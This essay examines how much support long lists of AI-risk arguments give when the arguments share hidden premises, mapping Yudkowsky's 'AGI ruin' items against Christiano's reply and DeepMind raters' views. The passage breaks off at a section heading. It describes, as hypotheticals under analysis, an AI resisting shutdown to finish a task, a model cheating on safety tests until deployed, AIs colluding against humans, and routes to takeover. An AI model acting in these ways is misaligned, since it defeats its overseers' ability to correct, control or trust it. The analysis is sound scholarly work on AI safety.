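# How Much a List of Arguments About AI Risk Is Worth When the Arguments Share Premises

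## Lists of reasons and what makes reasons independent

Researchers disagree about whether advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Many of them argue by listing ten, twenty or forty reasons for or against expecting disaster, and the length of the list itself impresses readers. How much the list supports its conclusion depends on whether the reasons can fail separately. If forty reasons all depend on the same doubtful claim, they all fail if that claim is false.

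Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, posted a well-known pessimistic list, *AGI ruin*, subtitled "A List of Lethalities", on the forum LessWrong on June 5, 2022. AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine with abilities as broad as a person's. The 43 numbered items range from how fast such a machine could outgrow human skill to what is wrong with the field of AI safety. He introduced them as a badly organised set of rants, which he posted after failing several times to write an orderly version.

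Paul Christiano, who then ran the Alignment Research Center, replied the same month with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), which lists 19 points of agreement and then 27 of disagreement. He noted that he was stating most of the disagreements without argument. Many of them concern how gradually AI will improve and how much developers can learn along the way. His list is more optimistic than the one it answers, but his first point of agreement is that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity.

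One commenter under Christiano's post suspected that many of Yudkowsky's arguments assume the same kind of AI, one that plans explicitly towards outcomes using an exotic decision theory. The commenter doubted that the first superintelligent systems would look like that. If the commenter is right, the 43 items amount to fewer than 43 independent reasons. In the comments on *reevaluating agi ruin in 2026*, a forum post that revisits the list, readers were still arguing about what some of the items meant.

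### Arguments, premises and independence

An argument is a set of claims, the premises, that someone puts forward in support of a further claim, the conclusion. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, writes out one such argument in full, for the view that people should worry less about AI takeover. Its premises, slightly shortened:

1. AI poses a risk to humanity's existence only because of human frailty.
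2. If so, reducing the relevant frailty reduces the risk.
3. There are good reasons to reduce that frailty anyway.
4. If all this holds, there is little need to spend heavily on scenarios of superintelligence or AI takeover.

In conversation, most people would leave out the fourth line and let the listener supply it. That makes it a hidden premise, a claim the argument needs but does not state. The paper marks this premise as open to debate, and someone could accept the other three and still reject it, for instance because human frailty may take centuries to fix. A premise that two or more arguments need, hidden or not, is a shared premise.

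Suppose two friends, Ana and Ben, tell you it will rain tomorrow. Ana saw it on her phone and Ben heard it on the radio. Their reasons sound different, but the phone and the radio carried the same national weather service forecast, so both reasons share the hidden premise that this forecast is sound. If you then learn that the forecast was for another city, you lose both reasons.

Two arguments are independent if, once the truth of the conclusion is fixed, learning that one fails does not change how likely the other is to hold. The truth has to be fixed because independent opinions can still agree by responding to the same facts. If Ana and Ben each look at the clouds to predict tomorrow's weather, their forecasts will tend to agree, and this is the kind of agreement that makes their opinions useful. To test for independence, suppose that tomorrow will be dry and Ana has said rain. If she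 misread a cloud, her mistake is no guide to what Ben will say, but if she repeated a wrong forecast they had both heard, Ben almost certainly repeated it too.

Suppose each friend is three times as likely to predict rain before a wet day as before a dry one. Three is then the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if the conclusion is true than if it is false. If the odds of rain start out even, two independent predictions multiply them by three twice, which gives 9 to 1, or a 90 per cent chance. If both friends are repeating the same forecast, their predictions multiply the odds by three only once, which gives a 75 per cent chance, and more friends repeating that forecast would not raise it.

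### Terms that the AI lists take for granted

Yudkowsky tells readers he assumes they already know what orthogonality and instrumental convergence are and why they are true. So he deliberately leaves at least two premises of his case out of the 43 items, and a newcomer needs to understand them, along with three other ideas.

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues ends, or behaves in ways, that its developers and users did not intend. This can happen even when developers specify the goal correctly, if the system learns something else. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls this a generalisation failure. For example, a robot that has only ever found its charger beside a door may have learned to go to doors rather than to the charger.

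Orthogonality is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If it is true, we can't count on a very intelligent machine to recognize that its goal is foolish and drop it. A commenter on *reevaluating agi ruin in 2026* points out that the claim is about which minds are possible and doesn't predict that a particular training method will produce a machine with a random goal. The same commenter calls it necessary but not sufficient for Yudkowsky's arguments about the systems that companies actually train. Another complains that the idea circulates in a weak and a strong version, so readers can easily take it for more than it is.

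Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources and staying switched on. A machine that fetches coffee and a machine that proves theorems both fail at their jobs if somebody unplugs them. Whether a machine would try to prevent this depends on how persistently it pursues its job, so an argument from instrumental convergence usually needs a further premise about persistence.

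That premise is often that an AI will pursue goals coherently, meaning it will act across many situations as if to bring about one consistent set of outcomes. Writers in this debate also call this goal-directedness or consequentialism. A chess program does it only on the board, and most people do it only in some situations.

An expected-utility maximiser is the idealised, mathematical form of the same thing. It assigns a value to every outcome, multiplies each value by its probability, and picks the act with the highest total, so it would choose a one-in-ten chance of something worth 100 over a guaranteed 8. Some writers cite coherence theorems, mathematical results about consistent choice, as a reason to expect capable AI to approach this ideal.

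### Why agreement between separate methods counts

Scientists have long put more trust in a result when several different methods reach it, and philosophers of science call this kind of support robustness. The standard example is the work of the physicist Jean Perrin, who in the early twentieth century brought together very different ways of measuring Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a fixed amount of a substance, and showed that their values agreed. The philosopher Wesley Salmon argued that this agreement would be a miracle if atoms did not exist, because the methods had so little else in common.

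The argument depends on the phrase "so little else in common". Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, review the conditions earlier philosophers set for independence. Sylvia Culp requires that the techniques not all use the same theoretical presuppositions to interpret their raw data. Ian Hacking trusted what shows up under several kinds of microscope because the instruments work by unrelated physics.

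The evidence for mesosomes failed the independence condition, and nobody noticed for years. In the 1950s and 1960s, cell biologists believed they had found a new structure inside bacteria. Philip Fitz-James reported seeing it with electron and light microscopes, after several ways of fixing the cells, and in living bacteria with a special stain. Biochemists purified mesosomes from more than one species, and work on their function continued into the 1970s. Then, partly because of new fixing methods, most scientists concluded that mesosomes were artifacts. Fitz-James's lines of evidence had all relied on a shared technique for preparing the samples. Stegenga and Menon call this kind of agreement pseudorobustness.

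A conclusion with pseudorobust support can still be true. In 1944 Oswald Avery and two colleagues argued from six kinds of test that DNA was the substance that turned one type of bacterium into another. Critics replied that all six tests used the same purified extract, and that the chemistry of the day could not rule out up to 5 per cent of protein in it, which might have caused the change. The objection to the evidence was fair, but Avery's conclusion was correct. Likewise, finding a shared premise in a list of arguments about AI lowers the support the list gives its conclusion but leaves open whether the conclusion is true.

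Shared premises are a problem when they have a real chance of being wrong. Stegenga and Menon doubt that any two methods in real science rest on entirely separate theories. If the common theory is as secure as wave optics, they treat its probability as practically one, and it drops out of the calculation. Similarly, all 43 of Yudkowsky's items assume that computers will keep working, but that is no reason to discount them.

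For the ideal case they have a proof, and it rests on the rule that gave 9 to 1 for the two friends. Write LR for the likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence E on a hypothesis H. If E1 and E2 are independent supposing H true, and also independent supposing H false, then

LR(E1 and E2) = LR(E1) × LR(E2),

so two pieces of evidence that each favour H must together favour it more than either does alone. Different instruments do not guarantee this. In their invented murder case, half the suspects come from the town of La Jolla. A blond hair and a drop of type A blood, both from the murderer, turn up at the scene. Of the La Jolla suspects, 60 per cent are blond and 60 per cent have type A blood, against 40 per cent each for the outsiders, so either clue alone points to La Jolla. But only 20 per cent of the La Jolla suspects have both traits, against 40 per cent of the outsiders, and the two clues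 together cut the probability that the murderer is from La Jolla from a half to a third. Hair analysis and blood typing share no assumptions worth mentioning. The dependence is in the facts about the suspects.

Hudson (2026), in *Convergence Arguments in the Philosophy of Science*, thinks the whole idea is overrated. He argues that if a scientist reruns an experiment with a trivial change, the second run counts as independent of the first, given that the claim is true. The scientist could then push the support for the claim up to its limit by repeating the experiment, which is absurd. Hudson attributes the problem to causes that the two runs share and that have no bearing on whether the claim is true. His objection works against anyone who checks only half of Stegenga and Menon's condition. It seems to have less force against the full condition, because a flaw in the apparatus would make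 the runs go wrong together when the claim is false, and the full condition rules that out.

Hudson's more important point for lists is that a common cause of people's agreement has to be shown to exist. He imagines three people in the sixteenth century who believe that the sun goes round the earth, one out of trust in the Church, one because Copernicus's arguments look weak, and one after reading Ptolemy. Someone might attribute their agreement to the Church's influence, but people today believe the opposite under the comparable influence of modern science, and nobody discounts their arguments for that reason. Similarly, most people who worry about AI have probably read some of the same essays, but that alone does not prove that their arguments share a premise.

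Stegenga and Menon write about evidence for empirical hypotheses and set aside agreement among models. An item on a list about future AI is usually closer to a model than to a measurement. Their warning about shared assumptions still applies to such lists, but it is less certain that agreement among the items adds support. Even for measurements, they find that agreement adds less support than philosophers have supposed.

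### The order of the procedure

Checking a list for shared premises takes seven steps, and they are the same whether the list is Yudkowsky's or Christiano's.

1. Write out each argument as premises and a conclusion, and add the hidden premises. An item with no argument behind it goes down as a bare assertion. It helps to bring in somebody who rejects the conclusion. Hudson quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who holds that inquirers with the same background assumptions are unlikely to notice the work those assumptions do.
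2. Map which arguments need which premises, and drop the premises that nobody seriously doubts.
3. Choose the structure. In a disjunctive case any one reason is enough for the conclusion, as when rain, illness or a flat tyre would each cancel a picnic. In a conjunctive case every one of several steps must hold. Other lists are neither, and simply collect pieces of evidence.
4. Calculate what the arguments jointly support, and enter a shared premise as a single uncertain factor, once, however many arguments need it. This has to wait for the choice of structure, because the same probabilities give very different answers in a disjunctive and a conjunctive case.
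5. Test the shared premises against evidence, starting with the ones that the most arguments need. A finding about a premise behind thirty items changes the standing of all thirty.
6. Remove each shared premise in turn: assume that it is false and see which arguments still stand. This removal test is worth doing even when the evidence favours the premise, since evidence about future AI seldom settles anything.
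7. Report the result as a probability or a range, name the shared premises it depends on, and say which arguments survived without them. The number of items on the original list does not belong in the answer.

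## Writing out each argument with its unstated premises

The first step is to write each argument out in full, which can take some work even when the argument is very short. A standard argument in the AI debate is that an AI told to fetch coffee will resist being switched off, because it cannot fetch coffee if it is off. The example comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In Scientific American, he imagined a robot with "the sole directive of fetching coffee" and argued that it would have a strong incentive to disable its off switch, or even to exterminate anyone who might interfere. On his account, the errand itself gives the robot a reason to stay on, so nobody needs to build in a wish to survive.

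The short form states two premises: the AI has an errand, and it can't run the errand while it is off. The conclusion doesn't follow from these alone. A washing machine can't finish its cycle if somebody unplugs it, and washing machines do not defend the plug. Written out, the argument looks more like this:

1. Somebody has told the AI to fetch coffee. (stated)
2. The AI cannot fetch coffee if it is off. (stated)
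3. The AI pursues the errand in every situation, including one where somebody reaches for the switch. (hidden)
4. The AI foresees that somebody may switch it off and that this would end the errand. (hidden)
5. No restraint that the AI acquired in training outweighs the errand. (hidden)
6. Therefore, the AI will resist being switched off.

Russell's robot has a *sole* directive, so it has nothing to weigh against the coffee. People who repeat the short form usually drop the word "sole", which leaves out premise 5. Yet Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who thinks fears of AI extinction are misplaced, attacked that premise in a debate with Russell. He replied that the example could matter only if people able to build superintelligent machines were foolish enough to give them such objectives with no safeguards. Russell also wants to make premise 5 false. He proposes building machines that are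 uncertain what people want and learn it from how people behave, and he argues that such a machine would let people switch it off. Premise 3 is empirical, since it depends on whether training produces goals of that kind.

### The negation test

We can test whether an argument needs a premise by assuming the premise is false, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the conclusion still follows. If it does, the argument doesn't need the premise.

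If premise 3 is false, the robot may fetch coffee as a kitchen routine, with no plans about anything outside that routine, and the errand then gives it no reason to guard the switch. If premise 4 is false, the robot doesn't know that the switch threatens the coffee, so it has no reason to guard the switch. If premise 5 is false, the robot may care about the coffee in every situation and still stop when someone tells it to, because its training made stopping matter more. The conclusion fails in each case, so the argument needs all three premises.

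The premise that the AI wants power doesn't belong on the list, because an AI with no interest in power would still guard the switch to get the coffee. The premises that the AI is conscious and that it dislikes people don't belong there either.

Another candidate premise is that the AI has some means of keeping people away from the switch. If it has none, it can still try, so whether the conclusion holds depends on whether "resist" means trying or succeeding. The conclusion needs rewording to settle this before anyone goes further. Russell's remark about exterminating people certainly requires that the robot have the means and that it find no milder precaution good enough.

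Plumer (1999), in *Necessary Assumptions*, defends a careful version of this test, which requires that the rest of the argument cannot be fully cogent if the proposed assumption is false. He worked on the American law school admission exam, which asks candidates to identify the assumption a short passage depends on. In one question, a railroad that carries both commuters and freight serves neither group of customers well, and the passage's author concludes that a successful railroad must choose one. The unstated premise is that a railroad that serves its customers badly will not succeed. Without that premise, the poor service has no bearing on whether the railroad succeeds.

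He adds limits that keep the list of premises from growing forever. He excludes general requirements of reasoning, such as the claim that some inferences are justified, and denials of far-fetched possibilities. An argument about brain size and schizophrenia doesn't need a premise that no visitors from space have been shrinking patients' brains with a ray gun, and the coffee argument doesn't need one about meteorites.

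The exam provides some evidence that people can agree on hidden premises. Between 1991 and 1996 its makers tried out 288 assumption questions, and reviewers later rejected 18 per cent of them over their content, usually because a question had two defensible answers or none. The rejection rate was the same for questions about flaws in an argument, and 24 per cent for questions about what follows from a passage. But the exam offers five answers to choose from, whereas somebody working on a list of arguments has to think of the possible premises first.

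Some textbooks teach a stricter test, in which denying the assumption must prove the opposite conclusion. That demands too much, because it would rule out premise 4, which the argument plainly needs. If the coffee robot doesn't foresee the switch, it might still resist for some other reason, say because an engineer programmed it to hold on to its power cable.

Miller (2019), in *A Hoard of Hidden Assumptions*, proves that the stricter test also fails to single out one missing premise. Call the stated premise A, the conclusion C and the candidate B. The strictest form has four conditions:

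- A and B together entail C.
- B alone does not entail C.
- A together with the denial of B entails the denial of C.
- The denial of B alone does not entail the denial of C.

Let A be "somebody has told the AI to fetch coffee" and C be "the AI resists being switched off". The statement "C if and only if A" meets all four conditions but explains nothing. Miller also gives a recipe for producing more statements that meet the conditions, such as "the AI resists if somebody has told it to fetch coffee, and otherwise resists only on Tuesdays, if at all". Except in extreme cases, there is always another candidate like this.

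So a negation test can rule a premise out, but a person still has to choose among the ones that pass. The textbook chapter *Implicit premises* advises that, where an author has made no attempt to link premise and conclusion, readers should supply the minimally necessary connection and then assess it. The logically weakest connection that makes the argument valid is always the bare conditional, here "if somebody has told the AI to fetch coffee, it will resist being switched off". But assessing that conditional means assessing the whole argument again. It is more useful to write down the reasons somebody might have for believing it, as premises 3 to 5 try to do.

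### What speakers leave out

People leave out premises when they talk as well as when they write. In *Why They Disagree* (December 2025, revised September 2026), Truong, Puranam and Koçak tried to recover the missing premises from transcripts of 463 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include Yudkowsky and LeCun.

Language models did the extraction. One model split the transcripts into single-topic pieces. Two others, working separately, summarised the speaker's claims and then reduced each summary to a chain, meaning a conclusion, its premises and the links between them. The first model then compared the two outputs and wrote the final version.

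The models gave every premise one of five labels. A premise is factual if it asserts that something is or was the case, a forecast if it asserts that something will be, causal if it links a cause to an effect, definitional if it fixes what a term covers, and moral or evaluative if it judges something good or bad. A factual premise can be false, because the label means only that the speaker asserts a state of affairs without giving a cause for it. In the December version, the models gave this label both to LeCun's claim that design can control AI behaviour and to the claim by Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist on the pessimistic side, that controlling superintelligence is fundamentally impossible.

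A premise counts as explicit if the speaker stated it, and as implicit if the models had to add it to connect the stated premises to the conclusion. This works only if the speaker is trying to be coherent, as the authors acknowledge. If the argument has a real hole, the models fill it, which may make the speaker look better than the interview warrants.

In the December version, about 96 per cent of the chains contained at least one implicit premise. Speakers stated nearly all their factual premises and about half of their causal ones, but left more than 90 per cent of their moral premises unstated. The authors suggest that speakers considered the moral premises uncontroversial. The coffee argument likewise includes a prediction that the AI will resist but no premise that this would be bad.

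For extinction risk, Truong and colleagues then compared each of 26 optimistic conclusions with each of 43 pessimistic ones, for a total of 1,118 pairs. The models found a real disagreement in 1,072 of these and looked for its root, the conflict that did not depend on any earlier one. Causal, forecast and definitional premises were at the root more often than their share of all premises would suggest. The main dispute was whether designers can anticipate what advanced systems will do or whether such systems will develop properties that nobody planned. On jobs, people disagreed about whether earlier waves of technology are a guide to this one. Neither dispute involved much disagreement about moral values. If that is right, the causal premises need the most attention when someone writes out an argument about AI, because people disagree about them and leave half of them unstated.

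The results are less solid than 1,072 pairs would suggest, because the pairs come from only 69 conclusions, and a single optimistic conclusion can appear in 43 of them. The December significance test treated the pairs as independent, and the revision corrects for this. In the December version, optimists seemed to use fewer causal premises and more forecasts, but in the revision the mix of premises does not differ significantly by attitude once the topic is held constant.

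Two human reviewers checked 200 chains for the revision. They found no invented content and accepted 196 chains without reservation. An earlier round had gone less well, with one reviewer noticing that the models had altered premises from the summaries. These checks covered the extraction of chains. For the later search for conflicts, the paper reports how often two models agreed when working separately. On extinction risk, they found the same conflict in about 74 per cent of cases and located it in exactly the same premises in about 60 per cent. The two models probably learned from much of the same text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two people working alone.

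### How finely to cut the premises

The December version traces the dispute between LeCun and Yampolskiy to one root, whether anyone can control advanced AI at all. The revision, based on the same interviews, finds three roots. It also gives Yampolskiy's argument about control its own chain of eight premises, whereas the December chain for his whole case had 31. Anyone who writes out arguments has to choose how finely to divide them, and that choice affects how much the arguments seem to share.

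AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* sets out eleven arguments as numbered premises. Nearly all of them rely on the premise "AI will be powerful", but "powerful" means different things in different arguments. In the argument about lone attackers, it means that AI supplies the labour that a huge project used to need. In the argument about malign agents, it means that AI systems can get their way against human opposition, and in the argument about speed, that events move too fast for people to respond. Any of these claims could be true while the others are false, so treating them as one shared premise would wrongly reduce the eleven arguments to about one. A premise is too coarse and should be split if different observations would count against it in different arguments.

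Stating premises too narrowly has the opposite effect and hides the ones that arguments share. The philosopher Robert Ennis gave the example "Mike is a dog, so Mike is an animal". The obvious hidden premise is that all dogs are animals, but Ennis pointed out that the speaker needs only "all dogs whose name begins with M are animals". If premises can be that narrow, no two arguments ever need the same one. An argument about a coffee robot would need to assume only that it persists in fetching coffee, and an argument about a theorem-proving machine only that it persists in proving theorems. Plumer replies that similar cases call for similar treatment, and nothing in the argument makes the dog's name matter. Likewise, unless somebody has a reason to think that the coffee robot would persist and the theorem-prover would not, the two arguments share a premise about persistence.

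A premise can also be too general. The philosopher Trudy Govier asked what "abortion is wrong because it's killing" assumes, and admitted that she didn't know. Plumer answers that with no further context it assumes that all killing is wrong, which self-defence seems to refute. Similarly, a chess program that lets its user close the window refutes "every machine with a goal protects itself", but nobody in the AI debate holds that view. A reasonable choice is the most general premise that the author would still defend after hearing the obvious counterexample.

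The premises also have to be stated at the same level of detail across the list. Premise 5 of the coffee argument could be split in two, one part about trained obedience and the other about trained concern for people. Either version works, but including the combined premise alongside its two parts would count the same doubt twice.

The working rule is to count a premise as shared only if an informed person disputes it and denying it defeats both arguments. One disputed premise is that a being with superior cognitive abilities can seize control from people. AI Impacts lists the objections that insects are everywhere without being very intelligent, and that calculators beat everyone at sums without dominating anyone. Denying the premise defeats the argument AI Impacts calls the second species argument, that humans dominate other animals through intelligence and would lose control to something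 more intelligent. It does not defeat the one called loss of control via inferiority. In that argument, AI systems can take decisions that nobody gave them, but people also hand decisions over voluntarily because the systems decide more competently, which could happen even if the systems could not seize control. So the two arguments do not share this premise, although both are about superior machines.

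It is harder to tell whether the malign-agents argument shares a premise with the second species argument. One of its premises is that AI systems will probably have the power to achieve their goals against people's will, and the list includes no reason for it. The two arguments share a premise if the reason is superior intelligence, but not if the reason is that companies will have given the systems money and machinery. Both readings are possible, so it makes sense to write out both.

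The rule also reduces Yampolskiy's case against LeCun from three roots to two. Truong and colleagues call the three roots in their revision independent, but in two of them Yampolskiy's side consists of the same premise, that existential risks leave no second chance. In one root it opposes LeCun's claim that good AI systems can be used against rogue ones, and in the other his claim that countermeasures have always followed new technologies. LeCun treats failures as recoverable, so the premise is in dispute, and without it Yampolskiy's chain opposes neither claim.

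## Mapping which of Yudkowsky's 43 reasons depend on which others

The next step after writing down the premises is to see which arguments share them. Yudkowsky's list is a good case because it is long and influential, and because he says in several places how one item bears on another. It has three lettered sections, and he divides the middle one, on the technical problems, into four parts.

Items 1 to 9 describe the strategic situation. Yudkowsky argues that AI will not stop at human ability, that a much smarter system could overpower humanity with little more than an internet connection, and that the world can't simply decide not to build one. Items 10 to 15 are about what he calls the distributional leap, the change from the situations an AI is trained in to those it is used in. Developers have to train an AI where its mistakes are survivable and then use it where they are not, and he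 expects the difference to break whatever made the system safe.

Items 16 to 24 cover outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment means giving the AI a training signal that rewards what people want. Inner alignment means getting the AI to pursue what the signal rewards, rather than something that merely coincided with it in training. Two of these items concern corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. Items 25 to 33 are mostly about interpretability, which means working out what an AI is thinking from its internal numbers. In items 34 to 36, Yudkowsky rejects three further schemes: living among several superintelligences, setting AIs to police one another, and keeping an AI in a sealed box. Items 37 to 43 are about the people in the field, who he thinks mostly choose problems they can appear to solve.

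These divisions group the items by subject, which is a poor guide to how they depend on each other. Item 11, on cheap and safe training, is under the distributional leap, and item 30, on checking an AI's proposals, is under interpretability. Yet both matter only if someone needs an AI to carry out one enormous, world-changing task. *Summary of “AGI Ruin”*, written by a reader, merges similar items, such as the two about AIs cooperating with each other, and puts the list under 26 headings, but it also sorts by subject.

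### Links that Yudkowsky points out

Yudkowsky treats item 3 as the most important, writing that "practically all of the real lethality" comes from having to get alignment right on the first critical try, the first time somebody runs a system able to kill everyone. Before the list begins, he says that none of the problems is impossible in principle, and that with unlimited retries people would find out within a hundred years which ideas work. By his account, then, the other technical problems would still be hard if developers could correct their mistakes, but they would no longer be lethal.

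In item 10, Yudkowsky attributes "a huge amount of lethality" to a second source. Developers can't train an AI by letting it do lethal things and marking them as wrong, because an unaligned system that capable would kill them, which is the point of item 3. So whatever alignment they achieve in safe conditions has to carry over to dangerous ones. This second source of danger is therefore mostly a consequence of the first, plus the assumption that safe and dangerous conditions differ a lot.

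His wording shows other links. He calls item 17 (nobody knows how to put a chosen inner property into an AI or verify that it is there) a "superproblem" of item 16 (training hard on a goal does not give the AI that goal). Item 22 ends with "therefore" and item 21's conclusion, that an AI's capabilities will generalise further than its alignment. He closes item 30 by calling it another form of item 7. He also appeals to the historical case of human evolution in items 15, 16, 21 and 22.

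An item may need a premise for its own point, or only for the step from that point to everyone dying. In item 20, for example, Yudkowsky says that the people who rate an AI's behaviour make systematic errors, and this point needs no special kind of AI. He then adds that an AI which perfectly learned and perfectly maximised their ratings would kill them, which assumes an AI that pursues a single quantity as hard as it can. Items 18 and 19 make different points, about reward signals and sensors, but end with the same lethal step. So somebody who denies that AI will maximise anything could accept all three points and still reject them as reasons to expect catastrophe.

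### Links that other readers noticed

In 2022, eight members of the alignment team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, rated every item. Their post, *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, followed team discussions about which arguments worried them most and what those arguments implied for their work. It summarizes each item in a sentence or two and includes anonymous ratings from agree to disagree, with comments from some raters. All eight had read the original list, but some rated the items from the summaries. They were speaking for themselves, not for DeepMind.

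The team sorted each row of the published ratings from most to least favourable, so a column does not correspond to a person. Readers therefore can't tell whether the people who reject one item also reject another, which is the information a map most needs.

The comments partly make up for this. One rater agreed with item 5, that building only weak AI is no solution, "assuming #4", the claim that the world can't refrain from building AGI. Items 8 and 9 each drew an agreement "conditional on #5", and one rater thought item 11 "seems like an instance of #7". Another found item 21 similar to items 8 and 15. A rater who mostly disagreed with item 12, that high intelligence is a drastic change of conditions, said it relies on the "sharp left turn", a sudden burst in which an AI's abilities would spread to new areas but its alignment wouldn't.

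In item 43, Yudkowsky says that the present situation is not what a surviving world looks like. A rater answered that anyone who puts the probability of doom lower than he does has to disagree, and that there is no real argument to respond to. If the rater is right, item 43 restates the list's conclusion and can't count as evidence for it.

### The map

The table below combines Yudkowsky's signposts, the raters' comments and the negation test. For each item, it records only the premises needed for that item's own point. If it also recorded the premises needed for the lethal step, finality and coherent goal pursuit would be listed for nearly every technical item.

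| Premise | Items that state it or argue for it | Other items that need it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can hold back AGI for long | 4 | 5, 6, 26 |
| Somebody must use AGI for a pivotal act | 6 | 7, 9, 11, 30 |
| A mistake at the dangerous level is final | 3 | 10, 13, 14, 24, 37 |
| AI reaches that level in a large jump | 12, 15 | 10, 11, 21 |
| Developers cannot set or check an AI's inner goals | 16, 17, 19, 25, 33 | 18, 26, 31 |
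| Capable AI pursues goals coherently | 22, in part | 23, 24, 34, 35 |
| People cannot check a superhuman AI's proposals | 28, 29, 36 | 18, 30 |
| Hardly anyone but Yudkowsky can recognise real progress on alignment | 38, 39, 41 | 40, 42, 43 |

The mapping includes 37 of the 43 items, seven of them twice. Many of the assignments are judgements, and another reader would move some. For example, item 31, that an AI can behave well to deceive its developers, could also be listed under coherent goal pursuit, because an AI with no lasting aims has little reason to hide anything.

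#### The pivotal act

Yudkowsky uses "pivotal act" to mean a single large action that stops everybody else from building an AI that destroys the world. His example is burning all the GPUs, the chips that AI systems run on. He says he doesn't advocate this and offers it as a rough measure of how powerful an AI would have to be to carry out a pivotal act.

Seven of Yudkowsky's reasons form a chain. Nobody can hold AGI back for long (4), so building a weak, harmless system achieves nothing, because somebody else will build a strong one (5). Whoever builds a strong one first must therefore use it to stop the others (6). No system weak enough to be safe could do that (7), so the builders will have to run one that could kill everybody (9). Rehearsing the act a million times would be too expensive (11), and no human can check the plan in advance (30).

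In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano rejects the idea of a pivotal act. He thinks aligned AI could gradually lower the risk by speeding up alignment research, demonstrating the danger convincingly and using up opportunities that a hostile AI might otherwise exploit. If he is right, items 7, 9, 11 and 30 describe the difficulties of a task nobody has to perform. Part of item 9 may still hold, since one DeepMind rater disliked the framing but still expected people to run dangerous systems for other purposes.

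The chain starts from item 4, so an objection to item 4 affects more of the list than an objection to item 30. *reevaluating agi ruin in 2026* argues that item 4 is probably wrong, and cites Yudkowsky's newest book, written with Nate Soares, against it. Building frontier AI takes exponentially growing resources and the close cooperation of many hundreds of thousands of people, and the review argues that serious governments could stop it for more than two years. A commenter replies that item 4 already allows for delay, since Yudkowsky claims only that restraint by the leading companies and countries can't work forever unless hardware and software progress stops everywhere. Both could be right, because a ten-year delay is a failure by Yudkowsky's standard but might still be long enough to make a pivotal act unnecessary.

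#### The first critical try

The premise behind items 3, 10 to 15 and 21, "a first critical try reached by a large jump", is better treated as two premises, because Christiano accepts half of it and rejects the other half. He agrees that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, but he rejects the claim that they can learn nothing about alignment from experiments and failures before then. He accuses Yudkowsky of equivocating between the two claims. Christiano expects developers to keep training an AI as it gradually becomes more intelligent, so that its alignment never has to survive a drastic change all at once.

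If Christiano is right about the gradual path, items 12 and 15 are false, because they assert the jump. Item 21 also fails, because it describes what happens once capabilities suddenly start to generalise far. Item 10 becomes much weaker, because alignment would only have to carry over a short distance. Item 11 is weaker too, because Christiano expects early systems to do impressive projects by combining abilities they learned on small tasks with quick feedback, at first in large collaborations with people.

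In items 13 and 14, Yudkowsky argues that some problems, such as an AI pretending to be aligned, will first appear naturally at or near the point of danger. A commenter on *reevaluating agi ruin in 2026* explains how this could happen without a jump in ability. The risk might stay close to zero through several versions of a model and then climb steeply, even if each version was only slightly better than the last. The commenter imagines a model that is one small step beyond a fairly harmless one and cheats on its safety tests until the company puts it to work. So the two items don't depend on a sudden jump in ability, but they do depend on mistakes being final, because otherwise developers would fix the problem when it appeared.

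Christiano has a separate answer to item 13. He thinks researchers can study deceptive behaviour in advance, and that solving it would let them study the problems it was hiding. He also thinks that failing to solve it would be fatal anyway, so he doubts that the hidden problems change the odds much.

Most of the comments on item 3 in the DeepMind exercise came from people who mostly agreed with it. One of them warned that if "dangerous" means that failure implies extinction, the item is true by definition. In that case, the substantive dispute is whether developers will reach the dangerous level without enough warning, which item 3 does not address.

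#### Inner goals

More of Yudkowsky's items state or support the premise about inner goals than any other premise. He claims that training an AI on a goal doesn't install that goal (16), that there is no general way to install or verify any inner property (17), that there is no known way to point an AI at things in the world rather than at its own sensor readings (19), that nobody can read the numbers inside the machine (25), and that the AI's thoughts are probably alien anyway (33).

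An exchange in the comments on *reevaluating agi ruin in 2026* shows how easily one of these items can reduce to others. One commenter defended item 19 against the reviewer, but after some discussion summed up their position as two claims, that we don't know what preferences current models have and that we have no reliable way to steer them. Another commenter accepted both and pointed out that they are items 25 and 17. Item 19 was supposed to add that there is a further, theoretical difficulty in getting an AI to care about the world itself, which the second commenter thought was false. So item 19 adds something to the list only if that disputed claim is true.

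Setting an AI's goals and checking them are different abilities, and progress on one might not bring progress on the other. In item 26, Yudkowsky supposes that checking works, and argues that researchers who saw that a medium-strength AI was planning to kill us still wouldn't know how to build a strong one that wasn't. In item 31, he doesn't suppose that researchers can set an AI's goals, and warns only that good behaviour proves little. One DeepMind rater who agreed with item 31 added that developers with interpretability tools needn't rely on behaviour. The two abilities share a row because Yudkowsky denies both in item 17, but anyone who tests the premise should test them separately.

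#### Coherent goal pursuit

Four of Yudkowsky's 43 items plainly depend on the premise that capable AI will pursue goals coherently, but he doesn't argue for it at any length in any of the 43. He comes closest in item 22, where he claims that general intelligence has a relatively simple core, which training finds. In item 23, one of the four, he repeats the coffee argument and concludes that corrigibility is unnatural for any system that reasons about consequences.

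In item 24 Yudkowsky considers two kinds of AI that developers could build. One wants what humanity would want on reflection and accepts no correction, and the other doesn't want exactly this but lets people correct it. He thinks the first is too complicated to get right on the first try and the second fails for the reason in item 23. So his objection to the first depends on finality and his objection to the second on coherent goal pursuit.

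Items 34 and 35 are about bargains between AIs. Yudkowsky argues that twenty superintelligences with different aims would cooperate with each other and leave humanity out, and that an AI that secretly wants paperclips would accept half the universe in exchange for approving the dangerous designs of an AI that wants staples. If each AI only answers the question in front of it and has no plans for the universe, the AIs have nothing to trade. Christiano objects to item 35 on related grounds. He says realistic safety schemes needn't rely on what the AIs want, because training can select for systems that raise compelling objections to each other's proposals.

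#### Checking, and recognising progress

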